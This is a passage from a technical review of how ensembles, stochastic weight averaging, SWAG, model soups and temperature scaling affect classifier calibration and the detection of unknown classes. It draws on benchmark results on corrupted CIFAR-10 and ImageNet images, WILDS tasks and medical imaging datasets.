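### Ensembles of weight-averaged networks

Wilson and Izmailov combined SWA with deep ensembles in a method called MultiSWA:

1. Train M networks from different random starts, each with its own SWA phase.
2. Average the weights within each run, which leaves M networks.
3. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics of each one.
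4. Average the M networks' probabilities for every new image.

MultiSWA needs as many training runs and as many passes per image as an ordinary ensemble of M members. Wilson and Izmailov found that it had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble on blurred CIFAR-10 images.

MultiSWAG fits a SWAG Gaussian to each run instead of keeping only the average, then draws S networks from each Gaussian:

p(k | x) = (1/(M·S)) Σ_m Σ_s p(k | x, w_ms)

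where w_ms is the s-th set of weights drawn from run m. The separate runs supply very different solutions, and the samples add smaller variations around each. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks per run, so five runs require 100 passes per image. With the settings of Maddox and colleagues, five runs also mean storing 110 numbers for each weight of the network, compared with five for MultiSWA. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble. The three combined SWAG models described earlier were already an ensemble of this kind.

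Both methods average predictions, so the argument about order applies to them too. Calibration on clean data is best when the temperature is fitted last, after the batch-normalisation pass and the averaging. MultiSWAG averages within each run and again across runs, and even the averaging within one run can lower confidence too far. With networks trained using Mixup on CIFAR-100, Rahaman and Thiery measured an ECE of 3.3% for single SWAG networks and 5.5% when they averaged the predictions of twenty.

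### Averaging the weights of fine-tuned networks

MultiSWA doesn't average weights across runs, because such averaging works only for networks in the same low-loss region. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are often in the same region.

Wortsman and colleagues (2022) called the result a model soup, in a paper of that name. Their greedy version works as follows:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one pretrained network with different settings, such as the learning rate.
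2. Rank them by validation accuracy and start with the best.
3. Try adding each of the others to the average in turn, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.

The last step excludes networks that a high learning rate has moved out of the shared region. The soup takes one pass per image, however many networks went into it. In experiments with CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, greedy soups were more accurate than the best single network on ImageNet and, on average, on shifted versions of it. Averaging the same networks' outputs tended to be more accurate than the soups on clean images but less accurate under shift.

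In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé and colleagues (2022) explain when this should help. For squared error and M networks,

expected error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + a term that grows with the distance between the networks' weights.

Training the networks in separate runs with different settings makes their errors less alike, which lowers the covariance, but it also moves their weights further apart. A shared start and moderate settings keep that distance small. Averaging the weights reduces variance, which Ramé and colleagues expect to dominate when the appearance of the images changes. It doesn't reduce bias, so it helps little when the networks rely on a detail that is no longer associated with the same class. On a standard collection of tests with unfamiliar image styles, their method was more accurate than SWAD, which averages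 weights along a single run.

The gains in accuracy don't carry over fully to calibration. When Wortsman and colleagues combined networks that differed only in their random seed, averaging the outputs improved calibration, but averaging the weights did not. In the equation for A − C, a soup can raise A but won't necessarily lower C, as the strange image in the section on weight averaging illustrated. Because a soup is a single network with new logits, its temperature has to be fitted after the weights are averaged. It also starts without the underconfidence that an ensemble of calibrated members would have as a buffer under shift.

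## Results on corrupted images and unknown classes

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling and deep ensembles on the same corrupted images, and later studies have reused their protocol. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet. On each dataset they compared a plain network, a network with a temperature fitted on clean validation images, an ensemble of ten networks, and several approximate Bayesian methods. They applied 16 types of corruption at five severities, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For CIFAR-10, they tuned each method's training settings separately to get the best log-likelihood on held-out clean images.

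### ECE across 80 corrupted test sets

The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the 80 versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Images | ECE | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
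| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling and the ensemble both helped throughout, but the ensemble's lead grew as the corruption worsened. At the CIFAR-10 median, temperature scaling achieved 87% of the ensemble's reduction in ECE, compared with 61% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the shares were 43% and 32%. This fits the earlier explanation of why a fixed temperature fails under shift.

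At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble. The ensemble's ECE also hardly changed between the lower quartile and the median. This may be because the ensemble was underconfident on mildly corrupted images, overconfident only on badly corrupted ones, and well calibrated in between. These figures cannot confirm that explanation, because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

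Dropout with 128 passes per image had a median ECE of 0.034 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ensemble's. Its upper quartile was much higher, at 0.174. On ImageNet, dropout came between temperature scaling and the ensemble at both the median (0.043) and the upper quartile (0.109).

Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration. Ovadia and colleagues ran a similar test on records of online advertisements, randomly replacing some of the input features. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble did not help either, with a median ECE of 0.100.

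### Brier scores and NLL

The ensemble had a larger advantage in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy.

| Images | Brier score | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 0.553 | 0.551 | 0.503 |
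| ImageNet | Median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.899 | 0.835 |

Temperature scaling, which cannot change accuracy, lowered the ImageNet median by only 0.007, compared with 0.066 for the ensemble.

The formula in the paper divides the Brier score by the number of classes. With ten classes, the divided score cannot exceed 0.2. Some of the published values are higher, so they must not have been divided, and they can be compared with the other Brier scores given so far.

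In the published CIFAR-10 results, the NLL labelled as the 25th percentile is higher than the one labelled as the 75th for every method, so the labels are almost certainly reversed. This does not affect the medians, which are 1.120 for the plain network, 0.871 with temperature scaling and 0.653 for the ensemble. The corresponding ImageNet medians are 2.912, 2.837 and 2.446.

### Network width and ensemble size

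Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of ten does better than one network simply because it has ten times as many weights. They doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original.

This is weaker evidence for ensembles than it seems, because the wider network was less than half the size of the ensemble. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, since each filter also has twice as many inputs. A wider network can sometimes match an ensemble, as the wide ResNet described earlier matched four ResNet-18s on a newly collected test set. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* also compared ECE on three pairs of clean and shifted test sets. Ensembles had some advantage over single networks on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, but their ECEs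 overlapped heavily on the other two pairs. The single networks had many different designs, though, so this comparison doesn't show how much an ensemble improves on a particular design, which matters more to a developer who already has one.

Ovadia and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble on increasingly blurred images. On CIFAR-10, the Brier score kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the benefit. A user could therefore expect much of the improvement in the tables from five members, with half the computation of ten, although the published quartiles are for ten members only.

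The benchmark did not include SWA. It also used a fitted temperature for the plain network but not for the ensemble, so it doesn't compare the two at their best temperatures. If the ensemble was underconfident on clean images, its fitted temperature would have been below 1, which would have lowered its ECE under mild corruption and raised it under strong corruption.

### Weight-averaged members on corrupted CIFAR-10

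Wilson and Izmailov repeated the CIFAR-10 test in 2020 with weight averaging added. They used a 20-layer ResNet and again applied 16 types of corruption at five severities. They replaced frost, which they had trouble generating, with Gaussian blur. They compared deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG as the number of independent training runs increased. All three had the same training budget, but with ten runs MultiSWAG needed 200 passes per image and the other two needed ten.

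MultiSWA generally had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble, most clearly with only a few runs or under strong corruption. MultiSWAG did better still on badly corrupted images, even when all three methods had many runs. On mildly corrupted images, its main advantage was needing fewer runs. MultiSWAG outperformed deep ensembles on these corrupted images, whereas Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as recovering much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles.

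A developer who already plans to train an ensemble has a good reason to average the weights within each run, because this lowered the NLL where ordinary ensembles perform worst. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better calibration, since NLL also falls when accuracy rises. With ten runs of each kind, MultiSWAG had the lowest ECE under strong corruption, but Wilson and Izmailov make no such claim for MultiSWA, and they did not fit temperatures.

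The result also provides little evidence about a single SWA network, which has no other runs whose predictions could differ from its own. In the STL-10 test described earlier, SWA alone barely changed the ECE. The CIFAR-10-C results compare ECE only between ensembles, so they neither suggest that SWA alone would do better nor rule it out.

### Four members at the highest severity

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) followed the 2019 protocol with ResNet-18s and ensembles of four, but used only the highest corruption severity. It averaged results over five random seeds and computed the ECE with 15 bins. BatchEnsemble members share one set of weights, which each member rescales with two short vectors per layer.

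| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.323 |
| Dropout, four passes | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.251 |
| Ensemble of four | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.308 |

On corrupted images, the ensemble's ECE was 11.7 points lower than the single network's, a reduction of more than a third. If both were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence was about 78% for the ensemble and 88% for the single network, so lower confidence accounts for 10.0 points of the improvement and higher accuracy for only 1.7. We would expect this from the inequality for averaged probabilities when members disagree often.

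On severely corrupted images, the ensemble was still about 20 percentage points too confident. Its ECE on clean images was just 0.007, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no warning of the problem. A hospital or carmaker that expects such severe corruption would need to correct the ensemble's confidence before relying on it.

BatchEnsemble was hardly better than one network. Its members disagreed very little, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. On corrupted images, the divergence was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the full ensemble. BatchEnsemble stored 11.2 million weights, compared with the full ensemble's 44.7 million, but took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the full ensemble and 15 for one network.

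BatchEnsemble had performed better in its original experiments, which used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. The 2026 study attributes the gap largely to this difference in scale. The study did not test temperature scaling or SWA.

The training method can matter as much as the number of ensemble members. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) studies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat regions of the loss. Ensembles of five ResNet-18s lowered the ECE under shift with both SAM and ordinary training, but the ordinary networks still had about twice the ECE of those trained with SAM. This result may not carry over to SWA, because the two methods reach flat regions by different means and SWA's benefit may not come from flatness at all.

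### The missing comparison

No published study seems to test plain SWA, temperature scaling and deep ensembles on the same corrupted images. The benchmark in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) comes close. It includes CIFAR-10-C, temperature scaling and SWAG, but its ten established methods include neither plain SWA nor a deep ensemble, although the abstract mentions ensemble methods.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that implements all three methods, lets users combine them and supplies corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so lack of software is no longer an obstacle to comparing them. Even a small experiment with five SWA training runs would help. Saving both the ordinary and the averaged weights from each run would let researchers compare single networks and ensembles of both kinds, each with and without a temperature fitted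 on clean images. Until someone does this, any ranking of SWA against the other two methods on corrupted images has to combine results from different networks and training schedules.

### House numbers shown to an animal classifier

When Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. Ensembles also had high entropy on the house numbers, and they were the most accurate method on corrupted images.

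A temperature above 1 raises the entropy on every image, so the network's predictions become less confident on the animals and vehicles it recognises as well as on house numbers. Users need the two kinds of image to receive different scores if they want to reject house numbers without rejecting cats, and higher entropy on house numbers alone doesn't show that they do.

In a test of networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident predictions for letters. In another experiment, networks learned to classify DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, and the test data included sequences from 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but even they were less than 65% accurate on the sequences to which they gave a confidence of at least 0.9, when every prediction for an unknown class was counted as an error.

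### Better calibration can leave detection unchanged

The usual measure for detecting unknown classes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown-class image. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Unlike calibration, the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their values.

Take an invented classifier with two classes, four known-class images and three unknown-class images.

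| Image | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Known | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Known | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Known | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Unknown | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Unknown | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Unknown | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Temperature scaling lowers the mean confidence on unknown-class images from 0.77 to 0.68. Of the 12 possible pairs of one known and one unknown image, the known image has the higher confidence in eight, both before and after scaling, so the AUROC stays at 0.67. With more classes, scaling can reorder some images, but the change is usually small.

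Temperature scaling does change which predictions pass a fixed threshold. If the classifier accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepts three known images and one unknown image at T = 1, but only one known image and no unknown ones at T = 2. Raising the threshold would have had the same effect. Anyone who adds temperature scaling to a system with a rejection threshold should choose the threshold again afterwards.

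Perfect calibration does not guarantee that a classifier can detect unknown classes either. The classifier from the first section that labels every picture "cat" has an ECE of zero, but it would give an unknown object the same confidence as a cat, so its AUROC would be 0.5. A classifier could also separate known and unknown classes perfectly and still be badly overconfident on both.

The two aims can conflict. A calibrated network should give a confidence of about one half to a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If it also gives one half to a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, its confidence does not distinguish the two images.

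An ensemble has a second signal for such cases, the disagreement among its members. Suppose two members both assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the pet, but for the house number one assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are identical, but the variance across members, summed over the classes, is zero for the pet and 0.32 for the house number. Real ensembles may not often provide this extra information. On shifted images of known classes, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* found that the variance added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

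### Detection results from 2026

Two 2026 studies, the BatchEnsemble study and Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CIFAR-10 networks with the same basic ResNet-18 design on images of house numbers. Ray (2026) compared a plain network, temperature scaling and an ensemble of five, among other methods. The BatchEnsemble study scored every image by the model's confidence, but for the ensemble Ray used the variance of the members' probabilities.

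| Study | Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | One network | 87.1% | 0.022 | 0.859 |
| Ray | Temperature scaling | 87.1% | 0.015 | 0.860 |
| Ray | Ensemble of five | 95.3% | 0.021 | 0.877 |
| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.893 |
| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | Ensemble of four | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.924 |
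| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | BatchEnsemble of four | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.888 |

In Ray's experiment, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on clean images by a third and raised the AUROC by 0.001. The ensemble had a higher ECE than the scaled network but detected house numbers better.

The size of the ensemble's lead in that experiment is hard to interpret. Averaging five networks that are each 87% accurate is unlikely to give 95%, and in the BatchEnsemble study averaging four added only about one point. Ray's single network probably stopped training too early, so the ensemble's members may have been better networks. The BatchEnsemble study is the cleaner comparison. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, its single network accepted 31.8% of the house numbers as animals or vehicles. The ensemble reduced this to 19.9%, which is a useful improvement but still about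 one in five.

Ray tried two other kinds of unknown image. On 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.827 for one network, 0.829 with temperature scaling and 0.878 for the ensemble. On images of pure noise, the ensemble did worst, at 0.893 compared with 0.914 and 0.915 for the other two. A method that helps with one kind of unknown image can hurt with another, so a developer should test on images like those the system might receive.

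Another option is a detector that uses a network's internal features. One that measures the distance to the nearest training images needed only one trained network and had a higher average AUROC over the three sets than the ensemble, 0.897 against 0.883. But it beat the ensemble only on the noise images, which it detected almost perfectly, and did worse on house numbers and CIFAR-100 classes. Ray's own detector reached 0.937 on house numbers after its last stage was trained on 5,000 other house-number images, but most users would not know in advance which unknown objects to collect.

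There is less evidence on weight averaging. In the test by Maddox and colleagues described earlier, plain SWA separated known from unknown classes less well than ordinary training. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) compares trainable weight averaging, a method related to SWA, with 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Trainable weight averaging learns how much each saved network should contribute, instead of weighting them all equally, and may also use networks from early in training. The table gives the AUROC in percent with confidence as the score, first for fine-tuning and then for averaging.

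| Network | House numbers | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0, 78.7 | 73.2, 70.2 | 72.5, 72.1 |
| VGG-16 | 67.5, 65.7 | 71.9, 69.0 | 72.4, 69.2 |
| Wide ResNet | 69.5, 74.6 | 72.8, 72.1 | 73.8, 74.6 |

Averaging lowered the AUROC in six of the nine comparisons. It also reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.9% to 72.6%. SWA usually improves accuracy, so the results may not apply to plain SWA. Shinohara and Aizawa's own version, which adjusts the strongest component of the final layer's weights separately, raised the ResNet-50's AUROC to 79.0, 74.3 and 75.2, and its accuracy to 75.0%.

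The measured benefit of averaging depended on the score. When Shinohara and Aizawa used a distance in the ResNet-50's feature space instead of confidence, the AUROC on house numbers was 71.2 for the fine-tuned network and 84.1 for the averaged one. Averaging had made the features much better at separating house numbers from known classes, but the confidence reflected only a little of that improvement.

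## Results on naturally shifted images

Two large studies measured calibration under natural shifts instead of artificial corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues compared temperature scaling and ensembles on eight tasks, and Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles with SWAG on images from WILDS. Neither tested plain stochastic weight averaging.

### Eight tasks and 420 networks

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
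|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (living things) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30 (living things and objects) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 182 | One set of cameras | Cameras at other places |
| DomainNet (everyday objects) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 2 | Slides from three hospitals | Slides from two others |
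| Chest X-rays (disease or no finding) | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Retinal photographs (diabetic eye disease) | 5 | One collection | Two collections with other equipment and locations |
| Mammograms (breast density) | 4 | One scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |

For each of eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six network designs from random starting weights and fine-tuned four large pretrained networks. On the four medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a fifth, pretrained on biomedical images and their captions. They did this with each of five training losses, training one network per combination, for a total of (8 × 6 + 8 × 4 + 4) × 5 = 420 networks.

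The losses included the ordinary NLL and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly uncertain targets. With four classes and the chosen smoothing setting, the target is 0.9625 for the true class and 0.0125 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probability more evenly, and a fourth loss combined it with label smoothing. The focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies with high confidence.

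Roschewitz and colleagues published their ECEs only as plots, so most of the results below are rankings.

### Single networks

For single networks, the corrections fitted with some texture photographs gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with these photographs was the most consistent. It didn't matter whether the textures resembled the images in the task. In a statistical test across tasks and designs, corrections with texture photographs differed significantly from those without, but not from each other.

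The worse results on clean images described earlier appeared on five tasks: Living17, Entity30, the retinal photographs, Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays. A hospital that rarely receives unusual scans might therefore do better without the textures.

Methods designed for shift lost the advantage they had on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, Kim and Kwon's energy-based method had halved one network's ECE compared with ordinary temperature scaling. That comparison was uneven, because Kim and Kwon gave unrelated images to their own method but not to temperature scaling. Under natural shift, their method was no better than temperature scaling that also used texture images. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on the mammograms, worsened some corrections on Camelyon17 and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

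Natural shift may also be harder for these methods to detect. Both can raise the temperature only if shifted images produce unusual logits or features. In tests by Su and colleagues, unseen kinds of object lowered confidence less than equally damaging corruption did, so natural shift may also change the logits and features less.

Developers who cannot fit a correction after training can instead train with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Without any correction, networks trained this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with the ordinary loss. Neither technique was as reliable alone. Among networks with a fitted correction, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

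### Ensembles of three

Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three randomly chosen networks. With every correction they used, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks gave the best results in the study.

Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging always gave a lower ECE on shifted images than fitting one temperature after averaging. On clean images, fitting it afterwards gave the lower ECE for five tasks: Living17, Entity30, the mammograms, the retinal photographs and the chest X-rays. This difference between shifted and clean images was expected from the effect of averaging on confidence.

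Texture photographs were very useful for single networks but often worsened the calibration of ensembles. They raised the ECE under shift on the retinal photographs, the mammograms and Camelyon17, and raised it even more on clean images. This is probably because textures lower each member's confidence by raising its temperature, and averaging the members then lowers the confidence again. In the earlier example of three networks with a temperature of 1.18 each, the ensemble's signed error was +0.07 on clean images and +0.01 on shifted ones. If textures had raised the temperature to 1.5, the errors would have been +0.11 and +0.05.

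Unlike the usual deep ensemble, which combines several copies of one design, these ensembles must have combined three different designs or, among the fine-tuned networks, three different kinds of pretraining, because there was only one network for each combination of design, loss and task. Such members may disagree more than copies of one design, which would make the ensemble more underconfident. The comparison with the average member also favours the ensemble. A developer who had trained all three networks could keep the best one, and the study doesn't show how much the ensemble would improve on that.

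### SWAG and ensembles on WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for three WILDS classification tasks: iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1. In FMoW, a network identifies 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images, and the shifted images come from years not covered in training. In RxRx1, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, and the shifted images come from new batches of the experiment. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained weights except in the final layer.

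The table gives results on the shifted images. The signed error is accuracy minus mean confidence, so mean confidence can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | One network | 70.8% | 84.8% | −0.140 |
| iWildCam | SWAG | 73.3% | 85.0% | −0.117 |
| iWildCam | Ensemble | 75.2% | 76.7% | −0.015 |
| iWildCam | Ensemble of SWAG models | 76.2% | 79.5% | −0.033 |
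| FMoW | One network | 51.8% | 87.1% | −0.353 |
| FMoW | SWAG | 52.0% | 84.7% | −0.327 |
| FMoW | Ensemble | 56.9% | 69.7% | −0.128 |
| FMoW | Ensemble of SWAG models | 57.0% | 69.4% | −0.124 |
| RxRx1 | One network | 8.3% | 34.5% | −0.262 |
| RxRx1 | SWAG | 8.6% | 38.7% | −0.301 |
| RxRx1 | Ensemble | 12.2% | 18.3% | −0.061 |
| RxRx1 | Ensemble of SWAG models | 12.6% | 20.4% | −0.078 |

The ensemble lowered mean confidence by 8 to 17 points and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. SWAG had a much smaller effect. On iWildCam, its whole improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, and on RxRx1 it made the network more overconfident. Using SWAG within an ensemble improved accuracy slightly on all three tasks but made calibration a little worse on two.

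An average over all images can hide poor performance on one group of them. In the region where the FMoW networks were least accurate, a single network classified 31.0% of the images correctly and had a signed error of −0.526. The ensemble classified 34.2% correctly and had a signed error of −0.271, which means its confidence was still 27 percentage points too high on average.

The image ensembles helped even though their members shared starting weights. Shared weights may have prevented a benefit on two text tasks, where Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer and ensembling changed almost nothing. On the group of online comments that the networks classified least accurately, the signed error was −0.353 for one network and −0.349 for the ensemble. They suspect that the members all ended in the same region of good weights, but they tried only one transformer.

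Much of the overconfidence was there before the shift. On clean images, the single network's signed error was −0.104 for iWildCam and −0.232 for RxRx1. Temperature scaling could have corrected this part, but Seligmann and colleagues did not test it. A rough estimate for iWildCam can be made by assuming that every image had the mean confidence. A temperature that removed the clean error would then leave a signed error between −0.03 and 0.00 on the shifted images, depending on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other species. That is about as good as the ensemble's −0.015, though the scaled network would still be 4.4 points less accurate.

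The published results don't show how well the iWildCam ensembles were calibrated before the shift. For several of them, the results on unshifted images are almost the same as those on shifted images (the plain ensemble's accuracy is 75.2% on both), which looks like a copying error.

### SWAG wins on corrupted CIFAR-10

In the same study, the methods ranked differently on CIFAR-10-C. For this dataset, Seligmann and colleagues trained 20-layer ResNets from random starting weights and tested them on clean images and at corruption levels 1, 3 and 5 (the highest).

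| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean signed error | Signed error, level 3 | Accuracy, level 5 | Signed error, level 5 | ECE, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | −0.045 | −0.128 | 68.9% | −0.217 | 0.217 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | +0.042 | +0.031 | 69.6% | −0.012 | 0.018 |
| Ensemble | 94.4% | +0.003 | −0.027 | 73.3% | −0.075 | 0.075 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0% | +0.099 | +0.117 | 72.8% | +0.082 | 0.082 |

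At level 5, SWAG's ECE was less than a quarter of the plain ensemble's. But SWAG was underconfident by 4 points on clean images, and the corruption happened to reduce its accuracy relative to its confidence by almost the same amount. The ensemble of SWAG models was more underconfident on clean images and remained underconfident at level 5. Its ECE was slightly higher than the plain ensemble's, but its NLL was lower (0.841 compared with 0.937) because NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than cautious correct answers.

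SWAG's lead might disappear if each method had its own temperature. Under the same simplification as for iWildCam, a temperature that removed SWAG's underconfidence on clean images would move its signed error at level 5 from −0.012 to between −0.05 and −0.08. The plain ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, so its error would stay near −0.075.

SWAG lowered confidence a lot on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images but only a little on WILDS, and the difference could come from the training as well as the shift. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from scratch with large steps, which scatter the saved weights widely. The WILDS networks were fine-tuned with small steps, so the networks that SWAG sampled probably made nearly the same predictions. Seligmann and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. The CIFAR-10 result may be due more to how they trained the networks than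 to the artificial corruption, so it isn't good evidence that SWAG would lower confidence as much in a fine-tuned network.

Ensembling, by contrast, helped on both kinds of image. At level 5 and on all three WILDS tasks, the ensemble was more accurate than a single network and much less overconfident.

### A false alarm on Camelyon17

Seligmann and colleagues left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison because batch normalisation causes much of the accuracy loss there. The means and standard deviations that a network stores during training no longer fit when a new hospital stains its slides differently.

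Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training slides, but a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on slides from the new hospital. Rescaling the new signal with the stored training values gives it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, but the next layer was trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of new slides restores 0 and 1, without labels or further training.

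When Seligmann and colleagues did this, the gap in accuracy between old and new hospitals vanished, as did the large differences between training runs. The networks were also better calibrated than with the stored values. A comparison of methods on Camelyon17 can therefore mostly measure how well each network performs with outdated statistics. This may affect some of Roschewitz and colleagues' results, since several of their designs use batch normalisation. The pass that SWA needs after averaging doesn't solve the problem, because it recomputes the statistics on training images.

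Batch statistics require several new images at a time, and they make the prediction for one slide depend on the others in its batch. If a batch contains only tumours, the rescaling may remove part of the signal that identifies them. Seligmann and colleagues never used stored statistics in their experiments, so a system that classifies WILDS images one by one might do worse than their results suggest.

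### Network design and pretraining

The choice of network can matter as much as the correction. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and three sets of naturally shifted images. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50.

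The best-calibrated networks were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a design built only from fully connected layers. None of them had convolutions, and their calibration also deteriorated more slowly as corruption increased, with or without temperature scaling. ImageNet-A exaggerates such differences because the way its images were selected puts networks related to the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, but the ranking was similar on the other sets.

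Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and found that more data made the networks more accurate but not consistently better calibrated. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of a 50-layer network on clean ImageNet images were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The researchers suggested that a network's design affects calibration more than the amount of pretraining data does.

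Larger networks in the same family tended to be worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues later found that calibration worsened with size, but their networks were trained from scratch, often on much smaller datasets. A large network can more easily become overconfident when it is trained on few images.

Newer results only partly support the 2021 conclusions. Hekler and colleagues tested three more recent pretrained networks: the transformers BEiT and EVA, and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. All three were underconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

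The newer networks' underconfidence helped offset the overconfidence that shift causes, as it does in ensembles. Their ECEs were 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNetV2 than on clean images, whereas those of the older networks were 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Temperature scaling removes this underconfidence. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and worsened its calibration on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt still benefited from temperature scaling on ImageNetV2 but not on the harder ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and vision transformer benefited on both sets.

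Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for its calibration under shift, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutions cause poor calibration. They attribute the newer networks' robustness to extensive pretraining on similar images. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate, as it had for older networks.

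Roschewitz and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and a comparison of two transformers of the same size showed that pretraining was the reason. Textures still helped, and temperature scaling with them had the best average of clean and shifted ECE on six of the eight tasks. The benefit from pretraining need not contradict the 2021 result. Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining for a task with over a million labelled images of its own, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, mostly on tasks with far fewer labelled images.

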